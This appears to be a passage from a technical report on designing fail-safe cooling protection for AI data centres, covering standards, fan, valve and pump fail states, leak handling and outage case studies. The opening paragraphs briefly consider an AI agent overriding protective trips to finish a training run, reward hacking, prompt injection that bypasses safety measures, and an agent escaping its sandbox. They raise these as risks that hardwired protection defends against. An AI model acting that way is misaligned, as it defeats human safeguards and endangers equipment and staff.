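An AI agent could interfere with protection without any hostile aim. If told to finish a training run quickly, it might treat a protective trip as an obstacle. TR 5469 describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that violates its designers' assumptions. An outsider could also misuse the agent. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems into bypassing safety measures. One AI-specific risk it lists is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads.

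There is a simpler problem as well. Protection that runs on the computers it protects will stop when they overheat or lose power.

A critic can rightly reply that all this supports restricting access, not banning learned components. An agent cannot alter a small neural network with frozen weights in a sealed box, but an ordinary PLC on the site's network may accept a new program from anyone with the right credentials. A rule against learned protection would not stop an agent with those credentials from reprogramming the PLC.

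A learned model needs updates when the plant changes, and each update needs a route into the control system. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, and it recommends designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. A hardwired trip needs no network connection, so it would still work if an AI agent escaped its sandbox.

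Staff must be able to open a breaker whatever the agent does, and the agent should not be able to open it on its own, because that would interrupt everyone else's work. A hardwired stop button meets the first requirement but not the second, since software may still be able to command the same breaker. Disconnecting one building also does not stop copies of the model running elsewhere.

### Faults that fixed limits miss

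The best argument for learned methods is that they could detect faults early. A worn bearing or a slowly clogging filter may change the pattern across many sensors while every reading stays within its limit. A learned detector could pick up that change well before any reading crosses its limit. CISA expects that as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints (fixed target values) towards anomaly detection.

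The risk depends on whether the detector can prevent a trip or only cause one. If the fixed limit and the detector can each cause a trip independently, a detector that misses a fault leaves the rack no worse protected than it would be with the fixed limit alone. The detector's mistakes can only add spurious trips, which are tolerable where "off" is a safe state. If the detector can block a trip, or if it replaces the fixed limit, the protection can fail to act on a fault that the detector misses.

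Spurious trips could still be frequent, because real faults are rare and even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each of 1,536 racks develops one real fault in ten years, and a detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of rack-days. On an average day the site would have 0.42 true alarms and 1.5 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be real. That proportion is high enough to justify sending a technician, but not shutting down racks automatically.

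The current edition of IEC 61508 already leaves room for such an arrangement. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker, quotes a passage that allows AI to support supervision in "diverse channels", meaning parallel paths that work by different methods. There is therefore a good case for using learned detectors alongside the fixed limits, but a much weaker one for replacing those limits.

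Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes a standard from late 2024 for machine learning in the safety-related systems of road vehicles. Developers who follow it define the conditions in which the learned part can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces them. Safety engineering can therefore accommodate learned components. However, carmakers have little choice but to use them, because nobody has written a short program that recognises pedestrians reliably. Data centres have less need for them because they can measure coolant temperature and flow directly.

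Critics of simple controls also object that they waste energy, since a fan that always runs at full speed uses much more electricity than one that follows the load. This objection mostly concerns normal operation, when a learned supervisory controller can still choose targets while a fixed trip provides protection. Full speed as a safe state uses extra energy only while the fault lasts. A fixed trip can still increase energy use in normal operation, because operation has to stay far enough below the trip point to avoid spurious trips, and a cooler target can require more energy.

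### Official guidance and standards

CISA and its partner agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to provide failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Their definition of industrial control includes building management systems, so the advice covers data-centre cooling.

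The sentence about language models leaves open whether smaller models are acceptable, and the same guidance does not object to the small trained models that some PLCs already run. It also accepts manual control as a fallback, which is reasonable for a water loop that warms over several minutes but not for a rack that reaches its limit in 20 to 50 seconds. Only the return to traditional automation is useful for those racks.

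The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest that in many applications it may be effective to use the simplest possible technology alongside AI, so that unknown failures cause no harm. Conventional systems could keep the AI's outputs within a safe range, and trust would then rest on the whole system instead of the AI component. The regulators do not rule out learned protection permanently. They expect that better verification methods may appear, and they accept AI where its benefits clearly outweigh the risk, such as when it spares workers from handling radioactive material.

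IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands and SIL 4 up to one in 10,000. Analog Devices says the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1, but the entry itself covers only AI used for fault correction. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, concluded that the standard had "no usable information" on the subject.

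The third edition will be more specific, using three classes from TR 5469:

- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. A simple model that engineers have fully analysed could belong here.
- Class II can meet them only in part, and developers need additional methods to cover the rest.
- Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. The draft third edition applies to Class I and, when used together with TS 22440, to Class II. It does not extend its software requirements to Class III. TR 5469 also has an example scheme that requires training to end before a model enters service, unless the model is separate enough to have no effect on a safety function.

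TS 22440 is meant to turn the discussion in TR 5469 into requirements. Its first part covers both learned components inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN. This section's arguments support the second arrangement.

### Which texts bind an operator

None of these texts binds a data centre operator by its own force.

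| Text | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an operator |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Published December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | Published September 2024 | None; its disclaimer states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, even for nuclear sites |
| IEC 61508, second edition | Current since 2010 | Recommendation, unless a law or contract requires it |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Not yet published | None yet |
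| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Information for developers, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | None yet |

Voting on part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). *Standards Development*, from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. Comments on a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

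A standard can still become binding if a customer or insurer writes it into a contract or a national law refers to it. Even then, IEC 61508 might not cover most cooling trips. IEC's draft mainly addresses harm to people and the environment, and makes its use for protecting equipment optional. An operator could apply it to an interlock that keeps technicians away from live conductors, but not to the rack's temperature trip.

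The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and its preamble gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. The Act does not ban learned protection, but it requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A system that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so these duties would not apply to a relay or an ordinary PLC trip.

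## How a fail-safe cooling layer is designed

A cooling system has to keep moving air and water even after its controls have failed. Engineered Systems' *The solution is complex when the equation is “N+1 = which controls?”* lists three ways to do this: the equipment can stay in its last state, it can switch to a preset state, or a duplicate controller can take over. Designers choose separately for each fan, valve and pump, and a state that protects against one failure can make another worse.

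### Fans

A variable-speed drive sets a fan's speed from a command signal, often a current between 4 milliamps (mA) for minimum speed and 20 mA for full speed. A cut wire carries no current, so a technician can set the drive to run the fan at full speed whenever the current falls well below 4 mA. With a signal that runs from 0 to 10 volts, the drive can't detect a broken wire this way, because 0 V can also mean minimum speed.

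Mission Critical's *The Coming Technology and Controls Convergence* describes open dampers and fans at full speed as the safest emergency condition for airflow. But a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a fan that normally runs at 70% speed needs 1 / 0.7³ ≈ 2.9 times as much power at 100%.

The full-speed setting for broken wires works only when the signal disappears. If a controller fails while sending a steady 4 mA, the drive receives a valid command and slows the fan. The setting also would not help against a central command of zero speed, as in Stein and Gill's example, but a minimum speed set in each drive would.

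### Valves

In a spring-return valve, the motor winds a spring as it moves the valve. If the motor loses power, the spring pushes the valve to one end of its travel. On the building's side of a CDU, that end is normally the open position, so the heat exchanger receives as much water as the pipes can deliver.

Buyers can also choose valves that close or stay in their last position when power or signal fails, according to *Leak Detection and Intervention*, a white paper by Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues for the hardware-sharing group Open Compute Project.

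A spring cannot correct a wrong command, because the motor still has power and holds the valve in the commanded position. A valve that has not moved for years may also stick. According to Vertiv's *CoolChip CDU 121 Operation and Maintenance Guide* (2025), the controller checks for this by comparing the valve's reported position with the commanded one, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 10%. By default it does this only every 15 minutes, which is often enough for planning maintenance but too slow for an emergency.

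### Pumps

A pump needs a reliable power supply and a fallback speed that does not depend on the controller. An engineer can provide the fallback speed with a relay that the controller must keep energised in order to set the pump's speed itself. If the controller stops working, the relay drops out and its contact selects a preset speed at the pump's drive. While the controller is working, a separate minimum speed set in the drive prevents it from running the pump too slowly.

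The preset pump speed depends on what the operator wants to protect. Flow is roughly proportional to pump speed, so at 60% of normal speed the coolant in a fully loaded rack would warm by about 17 K (10 / 0.6) instead of 10 K. If it entered at 45 °C, it would leave at about 62 °C, and some chips might throttle. That may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent damage, but an operator who wants computation to continue without throttling needs nearly full flow.

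Running at full flow uses little power compared with the load it protects. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) specifies that Google's openly published coolant distribution unit uses 74 kW for 2,000 kW of heat, less than 4%. Boyd, one of the companies that build the unit, says each pump circuit has fully redundant power feeds (Boyd, 2025).

Pumps also need a rule for stopping, because running dry can destroy them. Vertiv's unit stops after one second if the level sensor detects no fluid and the flow or pressure is below half its target. If the sensor detects no fluid but the flow is above half its target, the unit raises an alarm and keeps pumping.

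### Local loops and watchdogs

A local temperature loop runs in the cooling machine's own controller. It reads the machine's sensor and adjusts a valve or fan, while the central controller sends only the target. If targets stop arriving, the loop can keep the last one or return to a stored default. In HPAC Engineering's *Medical Data Center Controls Uptime, Energy With VFDs*, the project team discarded the control panels supplied with the cooling units and used the fan drives to run each unit independently.

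Local loops can work against each other. One air handler may cool hard because its sensor is near a hot exhaust, while its neighbour slows down. A loop will also steer towards a bad target unless its program limits the range of allowed targets.

When a controller freezes, its outputs usually hold their last values, so the plant seems normal until the load changes. A watchdog timer detects the freeze. It counts down continuously, and the control program has to reset it in every cycle. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and either restarts the controller or opens a relay that sends the fans and pumps to their preset speeds. The timer should be a separate circuit, because a timer within the control program can freeze with it.

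Machines can monitor each other in the same way by exchanging regular messages. Vertiv's CDUs send one every 100 milliseconds, while messages between NVIDIA's cluster software and a building management system (BMS) are five seconds apart by default. A receiver that waits for three missed messages, to avoid false alarms, would react after about 0.3 seconds at Vertiv's interval and 15 seconds at NVIDIA's. The longer delay matters because a 330 kW rack that has lost its building water may have only 18 seconds before its chips throttle.

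A watchdog timer detects when a program stops resetting it, but not when the program calculates the wrong fan speed and still resets the timer on schedule. It can also miss a frozen control loop if the programmer put the reset in a separate routine that keeps running. The reset therefore belongs at the end of the control cycle, after the program has updated its outputs.

### Manual switches and thermal trips

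Many motor starters have a switch with the positions "hand", "off" and "auto". In "auto" the motor follows the controller. In "hand", a properly hardwired switch bypasses the controller and runs the motor at a fixed speed.

The switch has no sensor, so someone has to notice the problem and walk to the machine, which takes too long to protect a dense rack. A technician may also leave the switch in "off" after maintenance. Some manual modes still pass through software, and in Amazon's 2019 Tokyo failure staff could not use one because the PLCs it depended on had frozen.

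The last protection is in the server. A processor measures its own temperature and slows its clock at a first limit. At a higher limit, it sends a signal over a dedicated wire, and the board's power circuits cut the supply without help from the operating system or the network. Cutting the power is the last step because it ends the computation. Between the two limits, the server's management controller may have time to shut the server down in an orderly way and save some of the work.

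These trips also protect the pipes. Berktold and colleagues write that every chip under a cold plate must have thermal throttling enabled, because without it the coolant could boil when the CDU stops and create a dangerous overpressure.

### Spare controllers or independent machines

Twenty years before Stein and Gill's 2018 article, the most common data-centre design used cooling units that ran independently at constant airflow. Newer designs use less energy because a central controller coordinates the machines. That controller may supply each air handler's start command, fan speed, air-temperature target and outdoor-temperature reading, so its failure can affect the whole hall. Stein and Gill's rule is that the loss of a single controller should not stop the cooling. They describe meeting it with either a redundant central controller or distributed controls that put each machine into a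 safe state on its own.

Stein and Gill warn that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it adds complexity and more points of failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose one controller fails once in ten years and a standby takes over successfully nine times out of ten. The standby then prevents 0.09 failures a year. If the changeover equipment stops both controllers more than about once in 11 years, the pair is less reliable than a single controller. Both controllers also usually run the same program, so a bug that freezes one may freeze the other.

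Siemens' *Redundant automation design* argues that automation often lacks redundancy, and that without it, even the best mechanical backups cannot ensure uptime. Siemens sells redundant automation, but its point is sound wherever every machine depends on one controller. Distributed control reduces that dependence, which makes a spare controller less important. According to ACHR News' *Control of Critical Environments*, most control systems get their reliability from a distributed architecture, and redundant control is an option for the most critical systems.

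With distributed fail-safe control, losing the central controller wastes energy but doesn't stop the cooling. However, an installer can copy the same wrong setting to every drive, and the error may go unnoticed until an emergency.

Distributed control also suits some kinds of equipment better than others. An air handler can run by itself, but a chiller needs water flowing through it before its compressor starts, so something has to coordinate the pumps and chillers. Stein and Gill note that many sites combine the two strategies, for example by using redundant controllers for the central plant and distributed control for the air handlers.

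CDUs can use an arrangement between the two. Up to four Vertiv units form a group and automatically select a lead, which sets the pump speed for all of them, while each unit regulates its own coolant temperature. If the network between them breaks, each part of the group selects its own lead. The pumps in a CDU from Aeons share the load by communicating directly, without an external PLC. Neither group has a permanent master whose loss would stop every pump, but the members of each group run the same software and could share a fault in it.

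### A leak and a hot chip

Water-based coolant conducts electricity, so a leak can short-circuit a live board. The safe response to a leak is to close the valve that feeds the rack, but a hot chip needs that valve open. The valve can have only one fail position. If it closes when it loses power, a blown fuse cuts off coolant to a healthy rack. If it opens or stays where it is, it can't stop a leak during the power loss. A blown fuse alone is probably more common than a blown fuse and a leak together, which favours a valve that stays open and needs power to close.

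Cutting power to the rack before closing the valve removes most of the conflict, because the chips produce almost no heat without power. Berktold and colleagues recommend telling the affected servers to shut down safely before the coolant distribution unit (CDU) stops.

The valve also has to close slowly. The pressure surge from an instant stop, known as water hammer, is approximately

density × speed of sound in the pipe × flow speed.

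Suddenly closing a valve on water moving at 2 metres a second in a steel pipe raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,400 × 2 = 2.8 million pascals, or 28 bar. Vertiv's unit has a default pressure limit of 6 bar. Closing the valve slowly reduces the surge but lets more liquid escape. If a hose came off a rack loop with a flow of 500 litres a minute, 100 litres could be on the floor in 12 seconds. Valves are therefore better at containing small leaks than large ones.

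Leak detectors can miss leaks and raise false alarms. The usual sensor is a rope containing two wires separated by insulating material, and coolant that bridges the gap lowers the resistance between them. A slow leak may evaporate before it reaches the rope. Berktold and colleagues report that cheap O-rings at a US national laboratory leaked for some time without triggering the building's leak detection, while staff had to keep topping up the loop. A rope that is too sensitive produces false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

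To limit false shutdowns, the white paper suggests placing two sensors close together. If either detects liquid, it alerts an operator, but automatic intervention starts only if both do. One failed sensor can therefore prevent the automatic response. More generally, the paper finds that the responses that interrupt the least computing leave the most risk of damage, and it leaves each operator to choose between less interruption and less risk.

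### How current AI racks respond to leaks

Meta has moved the decision into the rack. Arnold and Bowman (2025), in *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, describe Meta's version of NVIDIA's 72-GPU system, which has a separate rack management controller with the leak logic. Its response depends on where the liquid is:

- For a small leak at a cold plate, the controller only reports it, and staff can replace the tray later.
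- For a leak that reaches the tray, it switches to standby power and turns off the liquid cooling.
- For a leak in the rack's manifold or drip pan, it cuts the direct-current supply and the liquid cooling.
- For liquid on the floor, it reports the leak and staff inspect the area.

Meta can change which sensors trigger which response from the controller. The Open Compute Project's *Catalina Meta's Latest AI/ML System Overview* (2025) describes the controller as serving several of Meta's platforms, so the company doesn't have to redesign its leak protection for every new rack. According to Wccftech's *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72*, the controller sits at the top of the rack, where leaking coolant won't drip on it, and can shut the valves that admit liquid from the building.

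NVIDIA divides leak response among the trays, its cluster software and the customer's BMS. When the software detects a rack-level leak, it immediately turns off the direct-current output of the rack's power shelves and then notifies the BMS, which opens the breakers and closes the valves. Shutting off power before coolant is the safe order, but the notification travels over a network. A broken link could therefore leave the valves open on a rack that has already lost power, unless the BMS detects the leak with its own sensors.

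According to NVIDIA's manual for the cluster software, the default response to a leak depends on how many devices are leaking. If one or two are leaking, the software powers off only those devices. If three or more are leaking in the same rack, it powers off the whole rack and isolates it from electricity and coolant. It powers off a whole row of racks at five leaking devices, a room at seven and a building at eleven. An administrator can edit or delete any of these rules.

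The sample log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* shows why a count is useful. Between late December 2025 and the end of January 2026, two trays raised four "large" leak alarms, three of them on the same tray. Every alarm cleared within two minutes. The log does not record whether any liquid was present, but if one alarm were enough to isolate a rack, each of these would have stopped every GPU in the rack.

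By default, Vertiv's CDU raises an alarm when it detects a leak inside the unit, and shutting down is optional. Yet the unit's guide puts such leaks in its highest severity class, for which it recommends shutting down the computers immediately. It also recommends a separate leak detector wired to close the shut-off valves. With the default settings and no added equipment, the CDU detects leaks but nothing automatically protects against them.

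### When full cooling does harm

Running every fan and pump at full speed can overload a backup generator. Suppose a 100 MW site uses fifty of Google's 2 MW CDUs, and each draws 74 kW at full speed, for a total of 3.7 MW. If they normally run at 70% speed, they draw about 0.7³ × 3.7 ≈ 1.3 MW, so going to full speed adds 2.4 MW, not counting fans or chillers. If this trips the generator, the site loses all the cooling that the generator powered.

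One solution is to buy generators large enough to run everything at full speed. Another is to start the machines in stages, using fixed timers. In one failure study described in ACHR News' *The Heat Is On, But the CRACs Are Off*, the first generator connects after 10 seconds, fans and some pumps restart at 20 seconds, and the chillers and remaining pumps follow at 45 seconds. Full cooling capacity returns after eight and a half minutes. The CDU pumps of a dense liquid-cooled rack cannot be left off during such a sequence, so they have to stay on a UPS.

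Too much cooling can also cause condensation. Air at 25 °C and 50% relative humidity deposits water on any surface below about 14 °C, its dew point. If a site supplies chilled water at 10 °C and a valve springs fully open while the racks are lightly loaded, the coolant can fall below the dew point. Water may then collect on pipes and electronics and set off the leak sensors, and the leak response may shut down a rack that has no leak.

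Vertiv's unit measures the room's temperature and humidity and can raise its coolant temperature target to stay above the dew point. This prevents condensation only while the unit controls the valve, so a spring that forces the valve open defeats the protection. At a site with 45 °C coolant, condensation is not a danger because the indoor dew point is far lower. Failing open is therefore clearly right for a warm-water loop, but a chilled-water loop may need a mechanical stop that limits how far the valve can open.

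### What one CDU does when something fails

Vertiv's CoolChip CDU 121 fits inside a rack and has two pumps. Its maximum flow of 120 litres a minute is enough for 80 kW of chips at NVIDIA's minimum flow rate. The table gives its responses at the default settings.

| What fails | Fixed response | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between CDUs | Units that can still communicate select a lead and keep pumping | Separated units may regulate the same loop independently |
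| Signal from the controller to a pump drive | Urgent alarm | Pump speed depends on the drive's own settings |
| Power to one CDU | Other units in the group can start standby pumps after 75 ms; when power returns, the unit reaches the required speed in about 2.7 s | A rack with only one CDU has no flow during the outage |
| One of three coolant-temperature sensors | If it differs from the other two by over 1 °C for 30 s, the controller uses only those two | All three drifting together |
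| Pressure sensor used to control the pumps | Pumps hold their last speed | That speed may be too low |
| Coolant, with no fluid detected and flow below half | Unit stops after 1 s | The chips depend on their own trips |
| Flow from one pump below target | Alarm after 100 s | Chips may throttle before the alarm |
| Building water | Alarm once the coolant has been 2 °C above target for 2 min; low-flow alarm after 5 min | Chips may throttle before the alarm |

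The restart after a power cut is only just fast enough. A 1 kW chip may throttle three or four seconds after its coolant stops flowing, so even a very short interruption uses up most of the available time.

The response to a failed pressure sensor depends on how the sensor fails. If its wire breaks, the pumps hold their last speed, which was correct just before the break. If the reading first drifts upwards within the valid range, the controller slows the pumps to compensate, then holds them at the reduced speed once the reading becomes invalid. A hardwired minimum speed would limit the loss of cooling.

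The delay for lost building water is the most serious gap. Once the building stops taking its heat, an 80 kW rack with 100 kg of coolant warms by 80 kW / 400 kJ/K = 0.2 K a second. In two minutes the coolant gains 24 K, but at 45 °C the chips may have a margin of only 15 K. The alarm helps the technician who has to restore the water, but to act before the chips throttle, the rack needs a flow switch on the building's side of the CDU, wired to start a backup pump or reduce the rack's power within a few seconds.

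## Cooling failures in data centres

Cooling causes fewer data-centre outages than power does. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators, asked operators what had caused their most recent "impactful" outage, and 14% blamed cooling while 45% blamed power (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 2026). Only 96 operators answered, so the 14% represents about 13 outages, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. The categories also overlap, since an operator could count a voltage dip that stops the chillers as either a power or a cooling failure. The figures are a weak guide to AI sites because most of those sites opened too recently for Uptime to cover them in detail.

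A few operators have described their cooling failures in enough detail to follow them step by step, which helps explain why the protection failed in a way that percentages can't. Amazon's account of a failure in Tokyo is the most informative about the controls.

### A frozen control system in Tokyo

On 23 August 2019, servers in part of an Amazon data centre in Tokyo overheated and switched off. Amazon (2019) traced the failure to the central system that controlled and optimised the cooling. The system ran on several host computers so that one could take over from another. It communicated with the fans, chillers and temperature sensors either directly or through PLCs.

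Shortly before the failure, the control system was moving its work off one of the hosts, which requires the new host to collect the current state of all the cooling equipment. A bug in a supplier's code made the control system and the equipment exchange far too many messages, and the control system stopped responding. The redundancy therefore triggered the failure, which is the risk that Stein and Gill warn about.

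Amazon's cooling machines were supposed to go to maximum cooling if the central system failed and stay there until it recovered. They did so in most of the building, but shut down in a small part of it.

Staff then tried a manual "purge" mode, which bypasses the central system and quickly blows hot air out of the building, but that failed too. Both fallbacks failed because the PLCs that controlled some of the air handlers had also frozen. The frozen PLCs could not carry out the maximum-cooling default, and the purge command had to pass through them to reach the fans.

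The first servers switched off at 12:36. With the central system down, staff could see very little of what the cooling equipment was doing. They had to inspect and reset each affected unit and set it to maximum cooling by hand, and they discovered the frozen PLCs while doing this. Cooling returned at 15:21, and most of the affected virtual machines and storage volumes were working again by 18:30. The heat and the loss of power had damaged some of the hardware, and Amazon had to retire a few of the virtual machines and volumes that ran on it.

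Amazon disabled the type of changeover that had triggered the bug, and trained local staff to recognise the problem and reset the equipment faster. It also began changing the controls of the air handlers so that the purge mode would bypass the PLCs completely, as in its newest designs. Disabling the changeover protects only against this bug, and a manual reset depends on staff arriving in time, but the bypass should work no matter why a PLC has frozen.

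Amazon was still investigating with its suppliers when it published the summary, but it attributed both freezes to the bug and the interactions that followed. If that is correct, two levels of fixed control failed together because the same flood of messages reached both. A PLC that must answer network messages can fail because of the network, even if its own program is short and correct. A separate watchdog circuit for each PLC could have handled this failure.

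### A voltage dip in Sydney

Microsoft lost two data halls in Sydney on 30 August 2023 after lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles (29 km) away, according to Data Center Dynamics. The strike caused a brief voltage dip on the grid that tripped the chillers. Five of the halls' seven chillers were running and two were on standby (iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*), so there were too few standby chillers to replace the running ones.

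Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives the times, which are in UTC, ten hours behind Sydney:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | The grid voltage dips |
| 08:43 | Five chillers have failed to restart |
| 10:30 | Monitoring detects failures in storage and databases |
| 11:15 | Several restarts have failed to stabilise the five chillers |
| 11:34 | Microsoft decides to shut down the equipment in both halls |
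| 20:29 | All but two of the affected SQL database nodes have recovered |

When the automatic restart failed, staff had to fall back on a written emergency procedure for restarting the chillers by hand. Microsoft had three people on site that night, and it later conceded that the procedure was too slow for a failure of this size. The delay also made the restart harder. Data Center Dynamics reports that the chillers could start again only after Microsoft had switched off the computers and temperatures had fallen. Hot return water can make a chiller trip soon after it starts, as Wild found in other Sydney cases, so heat from the computers was helping to keep the chillers offline. Shedding some of the load earlier might have brought them back sooner.

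An article in Control Global, a trade magazine for control engineers, calls this an automation failure and notes that staff restarted the five chillers by hand. This is right about how the failure began, since no emergency procedure would have been needed if the equipment had restarted properly after the dip. But the timeline shows that manual restarts also failed at first, and by 11:15 the hot water would have been as much of an obstacle to better automation as it was to the staff.

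Microsoft shut down many storage machines in an orderly way, and the heat damaged components in others. As a result, every copy of some customers' data went offline. About half of the region's clusters for Cosmos DB, one of Microsoft's database services, failed or ran badly. Most services had recovered by 22:40 UTC, but the last did not return until 3 September.

After the outage, Microsoft increased its on-site staff from three to seven, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft blames insufficient staff and faulty chillers for Australia outage* (2023). It also said it was exploring ways to make its automation handle different kinds of voltage dip. The extra staff make sense for halls like these, where nearly two hours passed between the dip and the first storage alarms, but only better automation would help a dense liquid-cooled rack with just seconds of ride-through time.

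### Fire suppression in Frankfurt

In Amazon's 2021 outage in Frankfurt, a cooling control system failed and disabled several air handlers, and a protection system prevented staff from compensating for the failure. The air in part of the site warmed up, and servers and network equipment switched off at their temperature limits. These included several redundant network switches that depended on the same air, so many servers that were still running lost their connections.

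Data Center Dynamics reports that Amazon told customers its operators could normally have restored the cooling before anyone noticed. This time, a fire-suppression system had activated in a section of the building, and staff could not get in. Many data halls use gases that put out fires by lowering the oxygen level, which also makes the room dangerous to enter until it is ventilated.

The fire system protected people ahead of equipment, which is the right priority. The recovery plan was the weak point because it required someone to stand next to the air handlers. A hardwired reset or full-speed switch outside the protected area would have avoided that requirement, provided it could not feed air to a real fire.

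This conflict may be getting more common. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk found that the share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression rose by six percentage points in a year. They suggest that wider use of these systems and accidental activations may both have contributed. With 96 answers, the rise could also be due to chance.

Amazon has published much less about the Frankfurt failure than about the Tokyo one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, commits to publishing a full summary only when a failure has a broad and significant impact. As of July 2026, AWS listed a summary for Tokyo but not for Frankfurt, and the press reports do not establish why the Frankfurt control system failed or what Amazon changed afterwards.

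### A winter procedure in Aurora

The cooling failure with the widest consequences began with routine maintenance. CyrusOne, a data-centre company, owns a site in Aurora, Illinois, that hosts the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. In late November 2025, staff and contractors there prepared the cooling towers for freezing weather. This work includes draining towers so that the water in them doesn't freeze. A drained tower cannot remove heat by evaporation, so the remaining towers must take over its share.

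CyrusOne acknowledged that the workers had not followed the standard draining procedure and that this overloaded the cooling system (Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025)). The first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and, according to CME, eventually caused several chillers to fail. The site never lost power, so the computers kept producing heat.

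This failure developed slowly. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November, Thanksgiving Day. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that CME emailed its own clients about "technical issues" at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, which was 8:41 p.m. in Aurora and more than 16 hours after CyrusOne's warning. The people on site had far more time than any automatic trip would need, and some of what they did in that time caused further damage.

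CME had its own backup data centre near New York. It decided not to switch to that site because, based on the information it had, it expected the outage to be short. Trading in products from gold to interest rates stopped for more than ten hours.

A confidential report on the causes, seen by Bloomberg, suggests why nothing stopped the mistake. The site was about twenty years old, used outdated architecture and did not automate critical functions (Carrier Management, 2025). Other industry executives said that such sites can lack both basic automatic temperature controls and systems that can override human errors. Bloomberg does not list the missing functions, so it is unclear which would have helped. One plausible candidate is an interlock that prevents another tower from draining while the water leaving the towers is above a set temperature. It would need one temperature sensor and a few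 lines of PLC code.

The cooling had two spare units, according to *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025), but they did not prevent the outage. If staff carry out a procedure wrongly across the plant, they can disable the spares along with everything else. CyrusOne still responded first by adding more backup cooling, within days of the outage (*CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage*, Insurance Journal, 2025), which gives staff more time after a mistake. It also put more engineers on site, increased staff training and revised its cold-weather procedures to address the mistake itself.

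Outsourcing is another possible cause of the Aurora failure. The property company JLL runs about 50 North American data centres for CyrusOne, and some former executives and prospective tenants had worried that this would lower the quality of service. The failure is consistent with that worry but does not confirm it, because other operators use similar arrangements and in-house staff also skip steps.

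### Failures with less public detail

Amazon had another cooling failure in Northern Virginia in May 2026. A data centre overheated, and engineers throttled services and moved customers' traffic to other sites. The crypto exchange Coinbase had a long trading interruption (Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*). Amazon said it was bringing more cooling capacity online to recover the remaining hardware, and it reported the problem resolved the next day. It did not publish a root cause at the time, and in July its list of event summaries still had no entry for the failure.

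The remark about additional capacity does not show that the site started with too little cooling, since an operator would also need extra capacity after a pump or controller failed. Early statements can also be wrong. On the day of the Sydney failure, Microsoft said on its status page that a power surge was the cause, as Elastic's *Some hosts in Azure Australia East zone 3 are unreachable* (2023) records, but Microsoft attributed the failure to a voltage dip in its later review.

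At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research centre, an inverter blew in one UPS. An inverter turns a battery's direct current into alternating current. Every chiller and water pump stopped, and the data centre overheated. Staff began to shut down computers to reduce the load while engineers connected the failed UPS's circuits directly to the grid, after which the cooling restarted. When the staff presented the incident, they did not yet know why the loss of one UPS had stopped all the cooling. The repair left those circuits without a UPS, so even a brief disturbance on the grid could interrupt the computers.

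At the Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, the data centre's chillers stopped during record heat in June 2026, and the hospital had to move some planned appointments and procedures (ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026)). The weather is a likely cause, because chillers lose capacity as the outside air gets hotter and can trip when they cannot shed enough heat, but an outside observer could not distinguish this from a worn part failing under the extra strain.

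### What the failures have in common

The cases involve four causes: mistakes or gaps in fixed logic, a dependency shared by several machines, people's actions, and too little cooling capacity. Most cases have more than one.

| Case | Main cause | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 2019 | Fixed logic: a bug in the changeover between hosts | Shared dependency: both fallbacks needed the same PLCs |
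| Frankfurt, 2021 | Shared dependency: the failure of a control system disabled several air handlers | Shared dependency: every repair needed access to one area |
| Sydney, 2023 | Fixed logic: chillers did not restart after a voltage dip | People: three staff and a slow procedure |
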